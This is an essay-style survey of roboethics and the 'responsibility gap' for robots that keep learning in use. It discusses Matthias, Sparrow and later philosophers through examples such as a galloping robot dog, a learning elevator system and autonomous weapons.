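# Roboethics and responsibility for robots that keep learning in use

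## How responsibility for robots was divided before they learned in use

Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people design, make and use robots. It got its name in Italy in the early 2000s, and its founders assumed that some person was responsible for whatever a robot did. That person might be a designer (whoever specifies, programs or manufactures the robot) or an operator (whoever puts it to work and must direct or supervise it). This assumption fits a machine whose behaviour is settled before it leaves the factory, but it fits less well when a robot keeps learning in use, because its behaviour then depends partly on what happens to it after it leaves.

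### Roboethics and machine ethics

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and officially proposed it in early 2004, at the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo. Veruggio and Operto (2010) recall in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* that until then the word appeared in no encyclopedia and nowhere on Google. Veruggio wanted roboticists to face the ethics of their work earlier than nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had, since those scientists did so only under the pressure of what he calls dramatic and troubling events in *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005). At the symposium, philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and moralists debated with robot engineers for two days. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes in the debate. Some participants regarded their work as strictly technical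 and accepted no social or moral responsibility for it. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether robots respect social conventions, and a third group cared about long-term ones, such as the gap between rich and poor countries.

EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, then funded a working group that met in Genoa in February and March 2006, and more than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting roadmap. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) addresses the ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots rather than any artificial ethics of the robots themselves, mainly because the group was looking about ten years ahead and thought it premature to discuss robots with consciousness or free will. *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, which Veruggio presented at a conference on humanoid robots later that year, added that military robots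 and implants already raised urgent questions, and that nobody could build an ethics into robots before roboethics had become established in society.

Other sources give a reason based on principle. In slides published by the Nexa Center (2015), Veruggio describes robots as tools that are unaware of their creators' choices, and concludes that the creators are morally responsible. He uses the phrase "robot's ethics" only for a hypothetical robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose its actions. The Engineer's *Model behaviour* makes the same point, that ethics requires a person with free will, which a robot lacks.

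The argument from principle, unlike a forecast about the next ten years, does not go out of date, but it has no bearing on whether a robot's behaviour can be predicted. A robot can lack a conscience and still surprise everyone who built it. Veruggio recognised this. The roadmap includes a warning that robots which learn from experience may sometimes behave in ways their designers cannot predict, and in his conference paper Veruggio recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever nobody can guarantee correct behaviour. He also wanted robots to carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. He had no cases to support this advice, since, as he noted in the roadmap, robotics had not yet had to deal with any dramatic situation.

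Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in ethically acceptable ways. Someone working in this field might ask how to program a lifting robot to stop when a patient objects, while someone in roboethics might ask whether a care home should buy the robot and who checks on it at night. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots*, contrast machine ethics with engineering ethics, which holds engineers responsible in the hope that they will keep full control of what they build. They see robot ethics as drawing on both, and they point out that people write the machine's ethics. A designer who builds a rule of conduct into a robot is therefore responsible for that rule, as for any other design decision.

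Authors use the names "roboethics" and "machine ethics" loosely. Veruggio had said that roboethics is aimed at people, but in his early roadmap he asks whether it is the ethics of robots or of roboticists, and two questions later he mentions a need to implement roboethics in robots, which is machine ethics. Some writers use "roboethics" for every ethical question about robots, including how people ought to treat them. The focus on people has lasted nonetheless. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, a report on a seminar of roboticists, computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) also take responsible robotics to be about the responsibility of people, not machines.

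### The operator, the maker and the manual

The usual rule for deciding who is responsible for what a robot does is older than robotics. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, summarized it in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, written to show where the rule fails. As long as a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences. If it departs from the specification because of a flaw in its construction, the manufacturer is responsible.

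A machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal operation, and in response to what, so that an operator who has read it can predict the machine's behavior and decide how to use it. On Matthias's account, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual. By using the machine as the manual directs, the operator accepts responsibility for the consequences.

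Matthias uses the example of a candle to show that the rule does not depend on a written manual. Nearly everyone in a given society knows how to use a candle and what it may do while it burns. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person bears full responsibility, because people know that candles can set fire to things. If the candle explodes, however, the owner had no way to plan for it, because candles do not ordinarily explode, and so had less control over this candle than owners normally have. The owner's responsibility shrinks or disappears, and the manufacturer is responsible instead.

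A manual transfers control to an operator only through what the operator can learn from it. If a candle maker printed "may behave unexpectedly" on every box, the warning would transfer no control, because buyers could predict how the candle would behave no better after reading it.

The rule is rough in that it assumes the specification was reasonable. If a heater reaches the temperature on its label and scorches the wall behind it, it has worked as specified, but few people would blame only its owner. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote about lifts, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine whose manual does not properly describe its dangers.

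Even under the old division of responsibility, sometimes no one was to blame. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio from Earth. A sandstorm hides the ground, signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not hold the technician or anyone else responsible. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. The traditional scheme already allowed for accidents, so the absence of a culprit does not by itself show that a new kind of machine has broken it.

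### Technology as a tool

The manual reflects the instrumental view of technology, which holds that a technical device is a means people use for their own ends and has no ends itself. Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, takes this formulation from the philosopher Martin Heidegger and notes that it applies to a hand tool, a jet airliner and a sophisticated robot alike. On this view, blaming a robot makes no more sense than blaming a hammer, and the blame belongs to the designer, the manufacturer or the user.

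Gunkel finds two arguments in the literature for holding people, rather than machines, responsible. The first is that machines do only what people have programmed them to do, and so cannot be agents. Ada Lovelace made this point in the nineteenth century about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, which she thought could not originate anything. The second is that once someone blames a mistake on a machine, as a bank clerk might blame the computer, people tend to stop looking for the person whose decision caused it.

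Lovelace's point becomes doubtful when a robot learns, since nobody wrote the particular rule that the robot ends up following, although a defender can reply that somebody wrote the procedure by which it learns. The worry about scapegoats remains, because a company has just as much reason to blame a robot that learned its behaviour as one that did not. Deborah Johnson, a founder of computer ethics whom Gunkel quotes at length, holds a version of the instrumental view that is meant to still hold as technology advances. She argues that however independently future systems behave, they will still be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions.

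Gunkel himself doubts that every machine is a tool. He borrows Marx's observation that a worker uses a tool, whereas a machine takes the worker's place. A self-driving car, for example, is much like any other car, but it replaces the driver. Sullins (2006) goes further in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* He argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if, among other things, it is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition to do good or harm.

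Even if Sullins is wrong and the instrumental view is right, the view implies only that the robot is not responsible, which is less than its defenders often want. A particular person is responsible only if they too meet certain conditions, which depend on what "responsible" means.

### What it takes to be responsible

Causal responsibility means having brought something about. A robot that knocks over a kettle is causally responsible for the spill, as a gust of wind would be. Araiza-Illan and colleagues ascribe direct causal responsibility to robots but reserve moral responsibility for people. Tracing the spill back to a person can be hard, partly because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people now act within systems that spread a task over many humans and technical components, each of which affects the others.

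Moral responsibility concerns what we may fittingly expect of a person, or feel towards her, because of what happened. Matthias gives two versions of this idea. In one, a responsible person ought to be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. In the other, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Strawson, she is a proper target of reactions such as resentment, gratitude, blame or praise.

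Legal liability is an obligation to compensate for harm or submit to punishment. It can exist without moral fault. For example, a court may order a dog's owner to pay for a bite even if nobody thinks the owner is a bad person. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) contests this choice.

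Causation, blame and liability, as discussed here, concern past events, while a forward-looking duty concerns what a person must do from now on. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list several such duties for companies, including assessing how people might misuse a robot, training its users and writing a comprehensive manual. A manufacturer has such duties on the day of sale, when the robot has harmed nobody, and can neglect them without anyone ever getting hurt.

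Under the control condition for moral responsibility, a person is responsible for something only if they had suitable control over it. Under the knowledge condition, they are responsible for an outcome only if they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Matthias, who takes the phrase about suitable control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, treats knowledge as part of control. He argues that to have control, a person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

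It is better to treat knowledge and control separately, because a person can have one without the other. Someone across the room may see that a cleaning robot is about to drag a lamp off the table but be too far away to stop it. Someone with a thumb on the stop button may not know there is a reason to press it. The Mars technician lacked both, since he did not know the state of the ground after the sandstorm and the signal delay kept him from reacting in time.

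The words "should have known" also matter because Matthias writes only of what the agent knows. Read strictly, this would excuse an owner who didn't know that the machine overheats under a blanket because they never opened the manual. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse, since the owner could easily have read the manual.

Both conditions are necessary for a person to be morally responsible for the outcome, but someone who meets them may still have done nothing wrong. Marino and Tamburrini remark that suitable control can be interpreted in different ways, and that the choice of interpretation determines how far a person's moral duties extend. Very few owners of complicated machines have control if it means being able to foresee each movement, but most do if it means being able to confine the machine to one room or switch it off.

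### Four ways a robot comes by its behaviour

Engineers often call older robots "automatic" and newer ones "autonomous". *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) describes an automatic system, such as a driverless underground train, as one that carries out a limited set of prescribed tasks, cannot learn or set goals, and is highly predictable unless it malfunctions. An autonomous system learns from its surroundings, to varying degrees. It may learn how to perform an assigned task, choose which of several given tasks to work on, or discover possible goals for itself.

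Araiza-Illan and colleagues report that the International Organization for Standardization defines autonomy differently. By its definition, a robot is autonomous if it can do the job it is meant for without a person stepping in, relying on what it senses and the state it is in. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns round whenever it bumps into a chair is autonomous by that standard but automatic by Pianca and Santucci's. A robot described as autonomous in a brochure or accident report therefore may or may not learn. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to ask when the robot's behaviour becomes fixed and how much of it people had determined by the time of sale.

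In a programmed machine, a person writes the rules that connect what the machine senses with what it does. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may follow a rule to back away from a chair and turn by a fixed angle. An engineer can read that rule even if the vacuum's path looks haphazard. Matthias holds that errors in such conventional programs are always the programmer's, and that somebody can find, isolate and fix them.

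Some manufacturers train a robot's policy on examples or by practice, then stop the training and sell the result. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might steer around shoes and cables using a network that stays the same in every home. Nobody wrote its rule for telling a cable from a stripe in the carpet or can read that rule from the network's numerical weights. Matthias compares this to getting to know another person, because we can only present test cases and watch. Still, the manufacturer can test the same policy that the customer will use, and can test each update before sending it out.

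Learning in use, which the technical literature often calls online learning, is change in a robot's policy while it performs its tasks. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog Sony began selling in 1999, that adjusts its gait to improve its performance. After some trial and error it begins to gallop, because galloping saves battery power, and one day it runs into a small child in the apartment and injures him. No one at the factory had tested the gallop, because the robot only developed it in use. Matthias argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for the injury, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

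A robot that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designer must permit them. Marino and Tamburrini write that a buyer would like the manual to guarantee that the robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions, but the makers of a learning robot may therefore be unable to give that guarantee.

The line between a fixed policy and a changing one is not always clear. A vacuum cleaner that stores a map of the flat will take a different route in its second week, although its rule for using maps has stayed the same. This counts as learning in use only if the stored map is part of the policy. Matthias would probably count it, since he also imagines a Mars vehicle that learns by storing pictures of terrain with an estimate of how easy each stretch was to cross. But a new route matters less than a new gait. The manufacturer can state in the manual that the cleaner will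 change its route, so an owner who has read it knows roughly what to expect. A new gait, such as a gallop, brings different dangers.

In open-ended learning, a robot keeps acquiring skills without a fixed list of tasks, often by setting its own goals. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build such a robot. The robot generates internal signals when something is new or surprising, or when it is getting better at a skill, and these signals steer it towards new goals, which it then practises. Suppose a family buys such a robot to tidy the kitchen. Between chores it pulls at a handle and a drawer slides open. Its attempts are improving, so it keeps practising with drawers. The skill later helps it put away the cutlery, but also gives it access to the knives, which the family hadn't asked for.

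Van Lier and colleagues caution that learning with no assigned purpose is far from most applied robotics, where people build robots for a particular job. They still expect the techniques to be useful, because household tasks are often vague and homes differ. They also exclude robots that set their own final goals. In the kitchen, the family still decides what the robot is for, which limits the situations it will encounter. Even if mathematics can guarantee some things about such learning, the manufacturer cannot list in the manual the skills the robot will have after a year, because they depend on which drawers, handles and people it encounters.

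## The argument that nobody is responsible for what a learning robot does

If a manufacturer cannot say in the manual what a robot will learn to do, reading the manual gives the owner no control over what the robot learns. Matthias concluded that in such cases it is unjust to hold either the manufacturer or the owner responsible. Discussions still tend to start from his 2004 paper. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), on governing groups of people and AI agents, for example, opens its survey of the debate with him.

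Much of the paper is about engineering, because Matthias wanted to show that programmers had lost control of their products step by step as their techniques changed, until they had too little control to be responsible for what the products did.

### How programmers lose control

The progression starts with the conventional program, every statement of which the programmer writes herself and can explain.

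The programmer gives up a little control when she uses logic programming. She writes facts and rules, for example about faults in a motor, and other software searches for conclusions that follow from them. She no longer decides the order of the steps and may not know how the search proceeds. Matthias does not think this matters much, because she can still read and correct the facts and rules.

A neural network contains no such rules. Its trainer presents examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. This lets people train a network to make distinctions they could not spell out themselves. They cannot see what it has learned or failed to learn, but they still choose its structure and decide what its inputs and outputs stand for.

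Matthias thinks genetic programming leaves the designer with even less control. He explains it through a simpler technique, the genetic algorithm. To find a way through a maze, a computer generates many random sequences of symbols for left and right turns. It discards the sequences that keep hitting walls, recombines the rest and repeats the process until one gets through. The designer has still decided what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, the computer produces whole programs this way, so the designer has not written the code that finally runs.

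Mobile agents, such as space vehicles and electronic pets, also act at a distance from their makers, who cannot see what they do and may learn of a fault only when it is too late to step in.

Matthias says that the control a programmer loses passes to the machine and its surroundings. His account leaves out that designers choose what counts as success throughout. Whoever wrote the test that removes a sequence of turns for hitting a wall does not know which sequence will win, but does know that it will not keep hitting walls.

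### Why learning in use matters most

Reinforcement learning is the technique that troubles Matthias most. A machine that learns this way tries an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its policy so that actions with good scores become more likely. To find out whether other actions would work better, it has to try them, even though they may turn out worse.

His example is an office tower with ninety floors and sixteen elevators. For one week there is a conference on floor 34, and the control system should learn to leave idle elevators waiting there. When the conference ends, it should learn to stop. Engineers cannot train the system for this before they install it, because nobody at the factory knows about the conference.

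A machine that keeps learning in use continues to change after it is tested, so even a thorough test goes out of date. Matthias argues that such a machine must make errors in order to learn, so its errors are not simply defects that somebody should have removed. He grants that a mathematician might prove that the system will eventually approach some best performance, but it would still make errors along the way.

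The line between training and operation disappears whenever a machine learns in use, by whatever technique, so Matthias ties the problem too closely to reinforcement learning. A manufacturer can train a robot by reinforcement learning in a simulator, stop the training, and sell the robot with a policy that never changes again. Conversely, the Mars vehicle in Matthias's example learns while operating, by storing pictures of the ground.

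The unavoidable errors may not have to be harmful. An elevator can try waiting on a different floor without trying to move with its doors open. If engineers can restrict what a machine may try, they can permit some kinds of error and prevent others.

### The Mars vehicle, the elevator and the robot dog

Matthias returns to the example of the vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars, but this time the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about which kinds of ground are easy to cross. The operator gave no command that sent it into the hole. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, since it is reasonable to assume that ground that looks similar will be similar to drive on. The decision also depended on pictures the vehicle collected after landing, which were not part of the original program.

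In the elevator case, a learning system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer replies that the system had changed its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building. Matthias accepts this reply and argues that the manufacturer cannot justly be held responsible because it could not have predicted or averted the delay.

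The third case is the robot dog whose gallop injures a small child. Galloping saves the imagined robot's battery by reducing friction with the floor. Sony's laboratory had published experiments in which AIBO developed new ways of moving, for instance when its built-in step did not suit deep Persian carpets. Some of these experiments needed modified robots that Sony did not sell, but Matthias points out that the manufacturer could easily make the modifications. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible for the injury, and why, whether the parents are responsible because they switched the robot on, or whether nobody is because the robot's ability to adapt led to something unforeseeable.

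He favours the last answer, but the story leaves out relevant facts: whether the robot could detect a person in its path, whether anyone had considered limiting its speed, and when the galloping began. If the robot had galloped up and down the hall every evening for a week, the parents could have foreseen a collision as well as anyone, even if nobody could have predicted the galloping when the robot was sold.

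In the Mars case, Matthias stipulates that the programmer did good work, which is legitimate in a thought experiment. But if the cases succeed, they show only that a harm can occur without anyone at fault. They do not show how often this happens when a learning robot hurts someone.

### The argument in four premises

Matthias does not number his premises, but his argument needs at least these four:

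1. Neither the makers nor the operator of a robot that learns in use can predict what it will do.
2. People who cannot predict what a robot will do lack sufficient control over it.
3. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a robot does if they lack sufficient control over it.
4. Nobody else, including the robot, is available to be responsible.

It follows that nobody can justly be responsible for what the robot does.

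The premise about prediction is empirical, although mathematics also bears on it. Matthias gives a stronger and a weaker version. His abstract says that makers and operators are unable "in principle" to predict the machine's behaviour, and *The Accountability Horizon* attributes this version to him. Later he writes only that it will "typically" be impossible to predict or control the influence of the machine's surroundings. This weaker version allows for exceptions, which engineers might create deliberately, for instance by letting a robot learn in only one room. Researchers can use learning theory to test the strong version by trying to prove limits on what a learning machine will do. Engineers can test the weaker one experimentally by recording what they expect before a robot starts to learn and comparing this with what happens.

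Whether control requires prediction depends partly on what control means and partly on engineering. A farmer who tethers a goat cannot predict where it will graze, but knows it will not reach the neighbour's cabbages. Philosophers have to decide whether this kind of control is enough for responsibility. Marino and Tamburrini, who reject the responsibility gap, also raise this question. Engineers can then find out whether a particular safeguard, such as a speed limit or a stop button, keeps working while the robot learns.

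The argument also has to use "predict" in the same sense throughout. If the premise means only that nobody can predict every step of a robot dog, it is true, but it does not show a lack of control, because nobody can predict every step of a real dog either, and its owner may still have it under control. If the premise means that nobody could foresee that a robot which experiments with its gait might run into someone, that would be a serious obstacle to control, but it is much harder to believe. Matthias needs a sense of "predict" in which the premise is true and also shows a lack of control, and the example of the galloping robot does not clearly provide one.

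The third premise, the control condition, is a moral one. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study with evidence from the United States, Japan and Germany, illustrates it with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. Philosophers test a principle like this with arguments and possible counterexamples. Surveys can show whether people excuse those who lack control, but they cannot by themselves establish whether the principle is correct, because people may blame someone unjustly. Legal rules are also indirect evidence, since a court can order a company to pay without finding it at fault.

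The premise that nobody else is available combines a factual claim with the philosophical claim that the robot itself cannot be responsible. Matthias barely argues for the philosophical claim, and says that his problem concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines. Later writers make the claim explicit. *Instrumental Robots* gives the usual reason, that only moral agents can be morally responsible and current AI systems are not moral agents. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* identifies the same assumption in the debate and disputes it.

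The argument's factual claim is that no other person had enough knowledge and control to be responsible. But someone may have tested the robot, approved it for use around children or received complaints about it. Whether such a person exists varies from one accident to the next, so the evidence has to come from investigations and court records.

### What two footnotes concede

Matthias admits in a footnote that people can predict the behaviour of learning machines statistically. We might know, for example, that 97 per cent of elevators operate within 1 per cent of their best performance. He dismisses this knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors and is "therefore not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

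But responsibility does not usually require being able to predict exactly what will happen. A company that knows one in a thousand of its heaters will catch fire cannot say which ones will, but we would still expect it to answer for the fires if it sold the heaters without warning anyone. It knows what kind of harm to expect and roughly how much, so it can improve the product, warn its customers or decide not to sell.

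Matthias relies on this kind of knowledge himself. Another of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms because the programmer had correctly shifted the probability of error towards the less dangerous kind. If using knowledge of probabilities well can help to excuse a programmer, it seems that ignoring it could also be a reason to hold a programmer responsible.

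The average wait is also a poor statistic for his elevator case. Suppose a system answers ten thousand calls a day with an average wait of thirty seconds. If one person waits half an hour, the average rises by only about 0.6 per cent. The system could therefore stay within 1 per cent of its best average even though the executive missed his meeting. A manufacturer who wanted to prevent such delays would have to measure how often anyone waits more than, say, ten minutes. The example shows that some statistics are useless for a given harm, which is a reason to collect better ones.

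Matthias could have raised a more serious worry about statistics. Figures from last year's elevators describe this year's only if the machines have not changed in ways that matter, and a machine that learns in use may have changed. If it has, the 97 per cent figure is out of date. Whether anyone can set limits that remain valid while a machine learns is a question for learning theory.

In the other footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

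Who is responsible for one particular movement of the machine is a different question. The family of the injured child will probably ask more broadly whether anyone is responsible for the injury. If Sony had sold a robot dog that could teach itself to run and had said nothing about small children, the family would have an answer under the concession, because Sony would be responsible for a decision that it made before the sale and controlled completely.

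If the manual says that the robot may start to run and should not be on when a toddler is in the room, parents who ignore the warning bear some responsibility for any resulting harm. A vague warning does not make them responsible in this way, because it does not tell them how to prevent the harm. Responsibility is therefore hardest to assign when nobody could have written a useful warning and it was still reasonable to sell the robot.

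Matthias thinks using learning machines will often be reasonable, because society needs them for planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, where simpler machines cannot do the job. He adds that people often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines may have better information than their operators or act too fast for them. This argument has some force for a group of sixteen elevators, but little for a toy. Sony could have given its robot dog a fixed walk, like the rest of the industry's walking toys, without depriving any family of something it needed.

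### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The best-known later version of the argument is about war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the orders were clear. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime.

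Sparrow would blame the programmers if they were negligent, but they need not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case those who send it into battle accept the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

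The commanding officer is a more promising candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells may land off target, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow concedes that the officer may be responsible in the same way for an autonomous weapon that is merely hard to predict. But he thinks autonomy involves more than unpredictability. A fully autonomous agent acts on its own ends, so an officer's orders influence what it does but do not determine it. Once weapons are autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for their choices.

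The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To be responsible, Sparrow argues, it would have to be a fitting target for punishment, and punishment requires suffering. The machine would have to suffer in such a way that, if it later proved innocent, we would feel we had done it a serious wrong. Docking its wages or restraining it would not be enough. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in this way. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them, but do not understand enough to be fully responsible themselves.

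Sparrow's point about artillery poses a difficulty for Matthias. The robot dog is hard to predict, but it does not gallop for any end of its own in Sparrow's sense, so whoever sold it or switched it on seems rather like the officer who orders artillery fire. Writers often cite the two arguments together, but Matthias derives the gap from unpredictability, while Sparrow derives it from a stronger kind of autonomy. Sparrow says that existing weapons lack this autonomy and that its precise nature must remain "somewhat mysterious".

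The two also disagree about what to do. Matthias assumes that learning machines will remain in use and wants moral practice and legislation to adapt. Sparrow wants to keep such weapons out of war. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone answers for the decision to kill them. He allows for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a time. But he expects combat to become too fast for human decisions and enemies to attack the radio links, which will put armies under pressure to let the weapons attack without approval.

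Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps* that some writers try to avoid the gap for weapons by holding military commanders responsible, but that in other cases nobody has a comparable role. His example is a self-driving car that makes errors its developers could not reasonably have predicted.

### Four things that can go missing

Matthias and Sparrow both ask whom we may blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats this question as too narrow and distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be absent.

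Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. AI creates a gap in culpability by giving people new and legitimate excuses. After the robot dog injures the child, the parents and the manufacturer might both truthfully say that they could not have known it would do so.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis because an opaque system produced it. An engineer who visited the child's family and could not tell them why the robot had started to gallop would be in a similar position, even if nobody blamed her.

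Public accountability is the duty of public agents to explain their actions to a public forum, such as a parliament. It weakens when decisions move to technical experts, often at private companies, whose work the public cannot easily examine. A toy in a private apartment does not raise this problem, but it would arise if a city bought learning robots for its nurseries and relied on the supplier's word that they were safe.

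Active responsibility is the duty to promote certain shared goals and values, which includes preventing harm. The gap appears when the people who design or use a system are unaware of this duty, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. The engineers of the robot dog may have thought only about its battery and never considered that a faster gait could hurt a toddler.

This last gap differs from the one Matthias described, because somebody has a duty and is neglecting it, and may be blameworthy for that neglect. If investigators found that the engineers had never considered children, they would have found both a gap in active responsibility and somebody to blame for the injury.

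Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem. Large organisations have long been able to cause harm for which no individual member is clearly to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. A car with an automated driving system involves a driver, a carmaker, several software companies, other drivers whose data the system uses, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences. Their combined actions may cause a crash that none of them could have predicted. Learning makes this worse because it makes the system harder to predict and understand. An accident that seems to be nobody's fault is therefore weak evidence against learning in particular, since an equally complicated project without learning might have ended the same way.

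Some people worry about gaps in culpability for practical reasons. Those who expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People angry about a harm may also look for a scapegoat if nobody is properly to blame. The concern about compensation is the easiest to address, because strict liability can secure payment for a victim even when nobody is at fault.

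### Whether the gap is a lack of blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it.

The first part shows that Matthias's argument is missing a premise. Even if his four premises are true, they show only that nobody is to blame. To show that there is a gap, he also needs the premise that the harm calls for blame. He cannot take this for granted, because he accepts that when the remotely controlled vehicle is lost in a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is to blame and nothing is amiss. He would have to explain how a child's collision with a galloping robot differs from that loss. The injury is worse, but people also suffer terrible injuries in pure accidents.

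Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that responsibility gaps do not exist. In some cases the harm was an accident and nobody should be blamed. In others, a human is indirectly to blame. Someone who does damage while drunk may have had no control at the time, but could have prevented it by staying sober. Similarly, a manufacturer who could do nothing about the robot dog at the time of the accident might have limited its speed months before.

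Sparrow could object that the bombing in his example is neither an accident nor the result of an earlier mistake, since the machine killed deliberately and nobody was negligent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that an agent is blameworthy only if it can respond to moral reasons, which they assume autonomous machines cannot do. If so, the bombing is horrific, but the machine does not deserve blame for it. This reply will convince only people who accept that a machine could have reasons for killing without being able to grasp the reasons against it. Anyone who doubts that this is possible should also doubt Sparrow's example, which depends on it.

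In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control is not distributed as it should be.

Both could occur in the case of the robot dog. Perhaps somebody at the company approved the learning procedure without a speed limit, against a colleague's advice, and no record shows who. That would be an epistemic gap, which better records would help to close. If an investigation then found no culprit, that would not support Matthias's conclusion, since there may well be a culprit whom nobody can name. There would also be a control misalignment, because a procedure for saving battery power set how fast the robot runs in a room with a small child, when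 a person should have decided that. The misalignment would exist from the day the family switched the robot on, even if the child never got hurt.

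## Who can answer for behaviour that nobody predicted

If a robot dog teaches itself to gallop and injures a child, the parents might accept that nobody predicted this and still want somebody to answer for it. Gunkel groups the proposals for who could answer into three families. The first, which he calls instrumentalism 2.0, treats even a learning robot as a tool, so only people can be responsible for what it does. The second, hybrid responsibility, divides responsibility among a network of people and machines. The third, machine ethics as Gunkel uses the term here, assigns some responsibility to the machine itself.

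Gunkel does not choose among them. Most replies to Matthias are instrumentalist. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Gunkel quotes, takes this view. She argues that robots "are entirely our responsibility" because people determine what robots do, if only by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. But "our" could mean Sony's engineers, its shareholders or the parents who bought the robot. A useful reply has to name somebody and explain why it is fair to hold that person responsible for behaviour she did not predict.

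Gunkel worries that developers will be reluctant to release learning machines if they must answer for everything the machines later do. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations in 2016 and began to produce hate speech. Its engineers might have hesitated to release it if they had expected to take the blame. Gunkel grants that such caution could be good, as it is in testing medicines. It surely would be good for a toy that moves around among toddlers.

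### Foreseeing the kind of harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that people can be responsible for a harm without having control when it happens. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car and did not know when a seizure would come, but she knew that one might, and she chose to drive. Like Sparrow, the chapter compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but it concludes that the officer who arms the child is responsible for any civilian deaths the child causes.

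The owner of a self-driving car knows that it might hit someone, even without knowing when or where. The chapter therefore treats the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible, and adds that users who have not thought about the danger should have. With the robot dog, Sony is a better candidate than the parents, who may have known only that they had bought a toy. Sony's engineers would have known that a robot which experiments with its gait will sometimes move in untested ways near people.

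Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing something might go wrong is not enough to make a person responsible for it. People who go on holiday know that they might be mugged, but they are not responsible if it happens. The comparison is loose, because the traveller endangers only himself and there is a mugger to blame. The objection still has some force, because every careful driver knows that she might hit a cyclist, yet we do not blame her if one swerves into her path. The driver with epilepsy is different because she took a risk she should not have taken. If her doctors had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure, most people would judge her less harshly, although she would still have known that a seizure was possible.

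Someone who believes in the gap can therefore accept the example. It shows that people are responsible for unreasonable risks, whereas Matthias is mainly concerned with robots that were reasonable to use. So the question is whether it was reasonable to sell this robot, which depends on what its makers could have done to make it safer.

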